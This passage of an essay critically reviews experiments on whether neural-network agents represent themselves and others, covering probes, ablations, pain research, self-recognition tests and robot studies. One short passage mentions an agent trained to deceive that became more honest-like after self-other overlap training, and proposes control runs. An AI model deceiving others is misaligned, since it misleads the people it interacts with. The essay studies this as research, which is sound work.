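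Here, a "shared self-other code" means a detector that follows the state of both agents as the situation changes and also guides behaviour. A sceptic could reply that the network has only learned a more complex detector, one that responds to a mark beside the food when there is no frozen signal. The researcher can test this by varying the situation further, for example by fencing off the food. If the detector still follows the state for both agents through all such changes and guides behaviour, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it.

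### What probes have found about others' goals

The closest published experiments on small agents mostly use probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks on a continuous plane, one each, without colliding. Each agent's network took 14 numbers as input and had two hidden layers of 128 units. A linear probe of an agent's first hidden layer was 50–70% accurate at predicting which landmark another agent would end up covering, compared with about 33% by chance. Probes of the raw observation and of the second hidden layer were less accurate.

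Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to make one another's intentions explicit. The result has two simpler explanations. When the three agents split up, an agent's own target, which was easier to decode, rules out one landmark for its partners. Guessing between the other two would be right half of the time, which is the bottom of the reported range. An untrained layer might also beat the raw observation, because 128 random nonlinear units give a linear probe more features to use than 14 numbers do. The study didn't include that comparison.

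The study is also known for a failure to generalise, which was in the policy rather than the probe. Agents trained in the ordinary way developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks. When Matiisen and colleagues paired it with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks, the team succeeded 78% of the time if landmark 3 was left free, but only 5% and 2% of the time if one of the other two was.

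Probes of these agents looked unusually accurate because always guessing a partner's favourite landmark works well. The 50–70% figure therefore comes from agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, and those agents did cope with the new partners. The ordinary agents illustrate that a partner's goal can be highly predictable even when the policy adapts little to it.

Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, also ran an intervention. Two agents started at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and had to reach separate goals, each at the end of one of three corridors. They were penalized for colliding, and each knew its own goal but not its partner's. Cao trained a probe to read the partner's corridor from an agent's recurrent state. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to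 0.903 by the fifth step.

Cao then added the probe's direction for a given corridor to the agent's state during play. The action probabilities shifted a little at that step, but the agent's longer course of action didn't change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, and that effect was 1.35 times as large.

Cao's explanation is that the policy uses a different direction from the one that best predicts the partner's corridor. That is plausible, but the agent may also have had little use for the information. It had access to its own goal from the start, and its partner's goal mattered only for avoiding a collision. The partner's position was also visible and, after five steps, probably made its corridor much easier to predict, so the rising score needn't reflect an inference about intent. Cao also identifies the agents' shared network as a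 problem and plans to train them separately.

Information about others isn't always decodable. *SkyNet* (2026) probed an agent that played a card game with some cards face down. A linear probe could predict the hidden totals only in a version trained with extra outputs about hidden information, and only at one stage of its processing. There, it explained 7.6% of the variation in the agent's own hidden total and 16.8% in the opponent's.

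### Why readable information may go unused

A network with five actions uses at most four directions of its last hidden activation to choose among them, because only the differences between action scores matter. In a layer of 64 units, the activation can vary along the other 60 directions without affecting the agent's choice, but a probe can read all 60.

Training also puts little pressure on a network to remove harmless information, so if the input includes the partner's position, later layers will usually preserve some of it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story-writing language models, points out that information that predicts a future event may be there because it helps with the current step, so finding it doesn't prove that the model is planning ahead. Similarly, an agent could use its partner's heading to avoid a collision now, and that heading may happen to predict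 where the partner will end up.

### How an intervention can mislead

An ablation can push activations outside their normal range. For example, if a layer of two ReLU units has the activation (1, 0), removing its component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0.5, −0.5), which no ReLU layer can produce. If the agent then behaves oddly, the cause may be that its later layers have never received such an input. Setting the component to its average usually does less damage than setting it to zero. An interchange uses a value from a real observation but can still combine that value with others that never occur alongside it.

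Cao's injected vector had as large a norm as the agent's whole recurrent state, so it was likely to cause some disturbance whatever its direction. The random vector was therefore an essential control.

Patching a direction can also change behavior through an unrelated pathway. Suppose unit 1 responds when an agent is beside the food but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 makes the agent switch to the smaller food but is inactive in both observations. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0). Copying the source's component along (0.71, 0.71) into the base gives (0.5, 0.5), which turns on unit 2. The agent may then switch, and the researcher may conclude that it uses the food signal, although that signal never affects its actions in normal play.

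Copying larger and smaller parts of the activation can expose this. Here, copying the whole layer from the source gives (1, 0) and has no effect, and copying each unit by itself has no effect either. An effect is suspect if copying one direction changes behaviour but copying the complete activation doesn't.

A failure to change behaviour is also hard to interpret. The network may hold a second copy of the information, or the researcher may have removed only a small part of it. A null result from one direction, like most of Cao's, is therefore weak evidence that the agent does not use its partner's goal.

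### Training overlap up

Training a network to have more overlap is also an intervention. Carauleanu and colleagues found that their deceptive agent behaved more like the honest one after this training. To attribute the change to self-other overlap rather than to overlap in general, a researcher needs a comparison run that applies the same penalty to arbitrary pairs of observations.

In the food world, for example, the agent should eat in one half of a swapped pair with the main food and switch in the other. If the penalty made the last hidden activations identical, the network would give both halves the same action probabilities. The probabilities of eating and switching can't add up to more than 1, so the agent would choose correctly at most half of the time on average. Any penalty that makes these activations identical for observations with different best actions would reduce performance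 in this way, whatever the observations depict.

The arbitrary pairs should therefore match the swapped pairs in how far apart the inputs are and in how often the best actions differ. For example, the two inputs in an arbitrary pair could differ in where the smaller food is. The comparison run also needs the same penalty strength and number of training steps, and a third run should have the extra training but no penalty. If training on the arbitrary pairs changed the agent's behaviour towards others as much as training on the swapped pairs did, self-other overlap would have no special role in the result.

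Higher overlap doesn't determine what the agent will do, either. Another commenter on the 2023 talk argued that an AI that suffers when it sees someone suffer could learn to turn its attention elsewhere. In a grid world, an agent that shares its neighbour's hunger might bring the neighbour food or just move until the neighbour is out of view. An experiment that counted only helpful acts would miss the second response.

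### Felt pain and seen pain

Research on pain has gone through much the same sequence, from overlapping activity to cross-decoding and then to interventions. Like earlier studies, Krishnan and colleagues found that felt and seen pain both strongly activated the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. But their classifiers for each kind of pain performed at chance on the other. Within the overlapping areas, classifiers trained on one kind were less than 54% accurate on the other, and the fine-grained patterns that predicted the two kinds were somewhat negatively correlated (−0.31 in the insula and −0.41 in the cingulate). Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the most sensitive to a shared pattern, and that a classifier trained on both kinds of pain together would be better suited to finding one.

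Three months earlier, *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* (Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues, 2016) had reported successful cross-decoding. Nineteen women received painful shocks and disgusting tastes, and saw a friend receive them too. In the left anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, classifiers transferred between the participant's own pain and the friend's. However, they also transferred between the participant's pain and the friend's disgust, and between pain and unfair offers of money. The common signal may therefore be unpleasantness or arousal rather than pain specifically. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether F stands for eating or for a mark beside the food.

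One reply to Krishnan and colleagues is that only some people have a shared representation of pain, so group averages hide it. About a quarter of people report feeling pain when they see it in others. Li and colleagues found a weaker separation of self and other in these people, but only in the fine-grained patterns of brain activity. The overall activity of each region didn't differ between the groups.

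Interventions give some support for sharing. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* used hypnosis to reduce people's own pain, and their brains' responses to other people's pain fell as well. But hypnosis could have dulled their reactions to unpleasant things in general. The study also cites contrary evidence that people born unable to feel pain still show activity in the insula and cingulate when they see others in pain.

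The most complete set of tests comes from rats. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons while a rat watched another rat receive shocks, and again while a laser heated its own paws or tail. A decoder trained on neural activity during the observed shocks could estimate the intensity of the rat's own laser stimulation, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was only 0.13 in the opposite direction. The invented shared network can produce the same asymmetry, because the neurons that best signalled another rat's pain also signalled the rat's own pain, while other neurons signalled only its own. Decoding worked in both directions when it used only the 11 neurons that responded to both the observed shocks and the laser, but selecting neurons this way made success likely.

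Carrillo and colleagues then silenced the region with a drug in six rats and gave eight others salt water. The treated rats froze much less than the untreated rats when they saw another rat shocked, but just as much when they heard a tone they had learned to fear. This is close to what the 2023 commenter wanted, a change in the response to others without a change in a comparable response. But the drug silenced every neuron in the area, not just those that responded to both kinds of pain. The researchers also didn't test how the treated rats reacted to their own pain, so the experiment doesn't show whether both responses depend on the same neurons.

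## What would show a rudimentary self, if overlap does not?

A network would give better evidence of a rudimentary self than any overlap score if it used the same code for a state in the agent and in its neighbour, and also held a separately readable marker of whose state it was. Overlap can't replace these two findings, because the marker lowers the score, and a network that cannot tell the agent from its neighbour gets the highest score possible.

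### Shared content and a marker of whose it is

In the food world, an agent can be beside the main food or frozen, and either event can happen to the agent itself or to the other agent. The table lists the units that four invented networks might activate to represent being beside the main food. All the listed units are equally active. The networks represent freezing in the same way, with different units for the event but the same "me" and "not me" units.

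| Network | Agent beside the food | Other agent beside the food | Overlap | Event classifier | Owner classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared content only | food | food | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Shared content and marker | food, me | food, not me | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Marker only | food A, me | food B, not me | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Neither | food A | food B | 0 | 50% | 50% |

In a cross-decoding test from self to other, the event classifier is trained to tell "beside the food" from "frozen" when these happen to the self, then tested when they happen to the other agent. The owner classifier is trained to tell which agent is beside the food, then tested on which agent is frozen. In the last network, different units respond to the two agents beside the food, so the owner classifier can tell those cases apart. But what it learns does not help it tell which agent is frozen, because the network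 has in effect memorised four unrelated situations.

Only the network with both shared content and a marker passes both tests, yet its overlap is in the middle. That value is arbitrary because it depends on the marker's relative strength. If the marker is k times as strong as the shared content, the overlap is 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.99 for k = 0.1 and 0.1 for k = 3.

To behave well, an agent often needs to represent both what is happening and whether it is happening to itself. In the food world, the "shared" network had a unit F for "someone is beside the main food" and a unit S for "it is me". Its overlap between the self and other cases is 0.71. Removing S would raise the overlap to 1, but the agent could then no longer choose correctly between eating and switching to the smaller piece.

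Most grid worlds, however, build the marker into the agent's input. The running example has a separate input plane for the agent itself. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), each artificial agent sees a window of 11 by 11 cells with its own avatar always in the same place. A classifier that identifies the self from such an agent's network may be detecting the designer's labelling, which even an untrained network would pass on.

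### Several identical figures, one of which obeys

A better test removes the label from the input. The agent sees several identical figures, and its actions control only one of them. All the figures appear in a single input plane, and the environment randomizes their starting cells in every episode. Before the first move, swapping any two figures changes nothing the agent can observe, so with four figures, no network can pick the right one more than 25% of the time on average. To do better, the network has to store its past actions, identify which figure moved accordingly, and retain the answer.

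This takes only a few moves. Suppose that three decoys each move in one of four directions at random. The chance that no decoy has copied all of the agent's first t moves is

(1 − 4⁻ᵗ)³

which is 0.42 after one move, 0.82 after two and 0.95 after three.

*Marti-5* describes a program that finds its own racket in the video game Pong by a similar comparison. The program takes the 10% of its input numbers that change the most and treats each as a candidate for itself. For each candidate it calculates how much the last action helps to predict the next value:

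log₂ [P(next value | last action, last value) / P(next value | last value)]

The program keeps a candidate if the average is at least 1 bit, meaning that knowing the action roughly doubles the probability of what happens next. A figure that always obeys one of four equally likely commands scores 2 bits, and a decoy scores 0. The threshold works less well with fewer commands. With only two commands, a figure that went the wrong way one time in ten would score 0.53 bits, and the program would reject the figure it controls.

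Physical robots have faced versions of this problem. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Lanillos and colleagues in which a robot learned how its view should change as it moved, then had to decide whether it was in front of a mirror or a twin robot. Because the twin looks the same, the robot has to rely on whether what it sees follows from its own movements.

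### Shortcuts that remain

An agent can still do well on the test with identical figures without using information about its own actions. If its figure heads for the food while the decoys wander, the network can pick out its figure as the one moving most purposefully. To prevent this, each decoy should replay a path that the agent's figure took in another episode with the food in the same cell.

The agent may also be able to solve the task without working out which figure it controls. If the food is always at the top of the board, pressing "up" works for any figure. The best action has to depend on which figure the agent controls, and the researcher should check that a network without memory scores no better than chance.

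Small differences in the rules can also reveal which figure is the agent's. For example, the decoys might pass through walls that stop the agent's figure, or the agent's figure might pause whenever it eats while the decoys never pause. By contrast, if the agent chooses to stand still for one turn while every other figure keeps moving, this reveals which figure is its own only if it connects the stillness with its choice.

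A useful addition is to transfer control from one figure to another halfway through an episode. This would help distinguish a marker of the controlled figure, which should move to the new figure after a few steps, from a marker of whichever figure looked most purposeful at the start, which should not move.

### How people and AI systems do

*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) reports the most direct experiments. To play several simple video games well, 124 people had to work out which of a set of characters they were controlling. Their play was nearly optimal, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which can master much more complicated games, fell far short. This is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary agent develops a marker of itself just because it plays well. Most games don't require one, because the agent's character has a distinctive look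 or a fixed place on the screen.

Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, had vision-language models, which take in both images and text, control a body in a simulated room. The model can't see its body directly, so it has to find a mirror, work out the body's colour and walk to the cube of the same colour. In one condition the room also contains one to six other agents, some of which may have the same colour. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right cube in 71% of episodes, and two others in 67%. All eight are now well behind the strongest models.

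The control without a mirror is at least as informative. Nothing in that room reveals the agent's colour, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that scored 67%, still chose the right cube 52% of the time. The standard errors correspond to 21 episodes per condition, so the model succeeded 14 times with the mirror and 11 times without it. That is little evidence that it recognised itself among the others. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell to 38% without the mirror.

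The task with other agents can also be solved by shortcuts. The score depends on the colour of the cube, so a model that mistakes a neighbour of its own colour for itself still gets the answer right. The model can see other agents both directly and in the mirror, so it could find its own reflection by elimination, as the only body it never sees directly. The models' statements about themselves are little help either. Without a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for itself in every episode. When the mirror was restored but the instructions misstated the model's colour, its success rate was 14%, compared with 91% under neutral instructions.

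### The same film with different actions

The test with identical figures also offers a way to measure overlap without most of the visual confounds. Nobody appears to have tried it. Suppose there are two figures, one on the left and one on the right, and the network receives the picture and the agent's last action. The researcher makes two short films and plays each one twice, telling the network a different action each time:

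| What the film shows | Action given to the network | Figure that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Left goes up, right goes down | Up | Left |
| Left goes up, right goes down | Down | Right |
| Left goes down, right goes up | Up | Right |
| Left goes down, right goes up | Down | Left |

The network can identify the agent's figure with only 50% accuracy from either the film or the action alone, so it has to combine them to do better.

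Both showings of a film end with the same picture, so the walls, the food and the distance between the figures are identical. The design also balances the actions. If the left figure is now beside the food, the picture is a "self" observation after one showing and an "other" observation after the other. The researcher can then train the event classifier and the owner classifier on the network's memory.

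An untrained baseline is still necessary, because a recurrent network with random weights also mixes actions and pictures in its memory, and a classifier may be able to read the combination. The scripted actions should be ones the agent might plausibly have chosen. Otherwise the network may respond to how unusual its own behaviour is.

### A network that learns its own effects

Ye offers the closest thing to a step-by-step account of how a marker might develop. The small recurrent network from that study predicts a signal with four channels, each made of two waves and some noise. Its action a is added to the first channel with a gain of 2:

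x₁ ← x₁ + 2a

In the control, the action is random noise with the same average, spread and step-to-step correlation, so the network's state does not affect it. Ye trained both versions, then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. The first network recovered to 74.8% of its normal prediction accuracy and the control to 57.2%. Ye takes this as a sign that the first network had implicitly separated its own effects from the rest of the world.

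Predictability could also explain the result. In the first network, the action was a fixed function of the same internal state that the network used to make its predictions, so the network could learn the action's effect like any other regularity in the signal. The noise in the control had matching statistics but no such regularity, so it was less predictable.

Ye then added one more input, described as feedback from the agent's own body, which raised the share of "I acted recently" cases that the classifier found from 12.3% to 56.5%:

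τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

This input is a fading record of the size of the agent's recent actions. If the agent had been taking steady actions of size 1, the record would be about 1 when it stopped, 0.60 ten steps later and 0.08 after 50 steps, when the period that counts as recent ends. The network therefore received almost exactly the information that the classifier was trained to detect. The experiment lacks a control classifier trained on this input alone. Ye's figure is also a recall rate, which ignores false alarms, but a related test that counted both misses and false alarms gave 80.1%, against 64.4% for a control.

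The twelve failed alternatives are informative because several seem reasonable. Making the action stronger added 1.9 percentage points. A slow-fading memory of the network's state reached at most 34%. A more complex classifier found 1.4% of the cases, fewer than the simple one. A large extra layer did not develop separate parts for self and world. In Ye's test of whether the network could detect that another agent had acted on the same channel, it found fewer than 3% of the cases. That failure matters most for self-other overlap, because a network that can't detect the other agent's actions can't have a shared code for acting.

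One result looks much stronger, but it doesn't demonstrate the cause Ye proposes. Ye trained both networks to represent whether they were currently acting, then removed that part of the training and ran them for another 5,000 steps. A classifier was still 94.9% accurate on the network with real control but only 53.9% accurate on the comparison network. Ye concludes that a network keeps a self-representation only while it is useful for prediction. But all the weights were frozen during those steps, so the comparison network can't have unlearned anything for lack of use. The classifier's accuracy must have dropped because that network's inputs or internal state had drifted from those in training. The difference between the networks is interesting, but nearly all of these figures come from a single random seed.

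### A robot that learns several behaviours

*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* instead starts from the idea that the self is whatever stays the same while everything else changes. A simulated four-legged robot went through 50 cycles of learning to walk, turn on the spot and bob up and down. Only the reward changed between behaviours. The "self" was the largest group of units in each layer that were active together, and in the first layer it grew to about 80 of the 150 units.

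When the robot switched behaviours, the rest of the network changed more than the largest group did, by an average of 16.9 percentage points across ten runs. The gap was much smaller in eight control runs where the robot only walked. The researchers found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and a robotic arm. The effect of repeated switching therefore seems real, but the inference from a persistent group to a self is much weaker.

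Like the body, the flat ground, gravity, friction and the input format stayed the same throughout. A group of units that represented contact with the ground would therefore persist just as well as one that represented the robot. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the behaviours and changing either the body or the world. The existing results can't separate them, because each run used a single body.

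The measure may also favour large groups. To follow units from one behaviour to the next, the researchers paired each unit with a similar one in the next network. A unit with dozens of near-copies is easy to pair well, even if training has changed which unit does what. The largest groups in the walking-only runs were small, so they benefited less from this. Comparing groups of equal size and internal similarity would help to test for this bias.

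Two interventions tested whether the persistent group was useful. Freezing the weights into it while the robot learned a new behaviour had a small median advantage of 1.6% over freezing equally many weights elsewhere. Resetting its units did slightly more damage than resetting others (median difference 0.6%). When the researchers resampled the data, the effects went in the predicted direction 92.7% and 91.3% of the time, though a rank-based analysis gave more than 99% for both. Even if the effects are real, we would expect them from any features that several tasks share.

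### An agent whose position a classifier can read

Immertreu and colleagues trained and tested their position classifiers, which predict an agent's row and column separately, on 230,000 moments of play per agent. The agents had to find a staircase in a 15-by-15-cell room that sometimes contained monsters or hidden teleportation traps.

The first agent could see the whole map, so its position was already in the input. The classifiers were up to 35% accurate on one map and about 9% on another, where chance was 6.7%. Later agents had a memory and saw only the 5-by-5 or 3-by-3 block of cells around them. The researchers also left out positions near the edge of the room, where a visible wall would have revealed the agent's position. Accuracy for each coordinate ranged from 25% to 67%, with chance at 8% or 9%. At best, if errors in rows and columns were independent, the classifier would identify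 the exact cell about 45% of the time.

The agents with memory must have retained something about where they had been, but an agent can do that by counting its steps since it last saw a wall, as a robot vacuum cleaner might. The chance level is also too low a baseline, because it assumes that the agent visits every row and column equally often. If the agent spent 30% of its time in one column, always guessing that column would be right 30% of the time. Immertreu and colleagues report neither that baseline nor an untrained one.

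The rooms with monsters allowed a further control. If a classifier could locate a monster as accurately as it locates the agent, the agent's position would be one of several tracked locations. Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet separated a self-model from a world model. They suggest giving future agents internal states to maintain, and altering the activations that represent position to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

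### Does the word "proto-self" add anything?

Suppose an agent passed the test with identical figures and fair decoys, and a researcher found both a shared code and a marker that the agent used. One view is that this agent would have a proto-self, because a proto-self consists of nothing more. In *The computational self*, the Yale philosopher Laurie Paul calls the task of finding oneself in a first-person game "the avatar problem" and argues that people do the same thing in ordinary life when they combine what they see and feel with outside representations of themselves, such as a dot on a map. If an agent solves the problem with the same computation, anyone who denies that it has a proto-self needs to explain what is missing.

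A network may track the positions of ten objects, but every plan starts from the one the marker picks out. If a researcher moved the marker from the second figure to the fourth, the agent should start steering as if it were the fourth, whatever its goal at that moment. No other variable in the network would have such a general effect, so "rudimentary self" seems a reasonable name for the marker.

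A sceptic can reply that a very short program would pass the same test. The program gives each figure a point whenever the figure moves as commanded, then steers the figure with the most points. Moving its marker to another figure would also redirect all its plans. Most people would say that this program tracks the object it controls, and would see no reason to add that it has a self.

A result involving tools also supports the sceptic's point. Nunes and colleagues trained a network to predict how a robot's appearance would change with its actions, using a small set of features reserved for the agent. Those features came to include tools the robot was holding. This isn't a defect in the method, since human body representations also stretch to include tools. But it does suggest that the network had learned what moves with the robot's commands rather than what the robot is.

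The sceptic thinks a rudimentary self needs a body that the agent has to look after, as in Damasio's account, and that grid-world agents lack one. Unlike an animal, which can't exchange its body for a healthier one, an agent on a grid loses nothing when control passes to another figure.

This standard also has a problem, because regulation is as easy to program as tracking. An energy level that falls by 1 each turn and rises with food takes only a few more lines of code. If the sceptic accepts those lines as enough for a proto-self, they can no longer object that simple programs don't qualify. If they reject them because the number doesn't really keep the agent running, then no simulated agent could qualify, and no grid-world experiment would bear on the question.

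An experiment could at least show whether the two sides mean the same variable. In it, the agent's actions would move the second figure, but the agent's energy would rise only when the fourth figure ate. To survive, the agent would have to use the second figure to push food towards the fourth. Its network would need one marker for the figure it controls and another for the figure that must eat. In animals these are almost always the same body, which may be why a single word seems enough. If the agent kept the two markers separate, that separation would be the more interesting finding, and calling either marker "the self" would hide it.

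Nobody appears to have run that experiment either. Until someone does, a successful agent would be better described as having "a variable that tracks the controlled figure" than a "proto-self". The first description is easier to prove wrong, because the variable should switch to the new figure whenever control moves.
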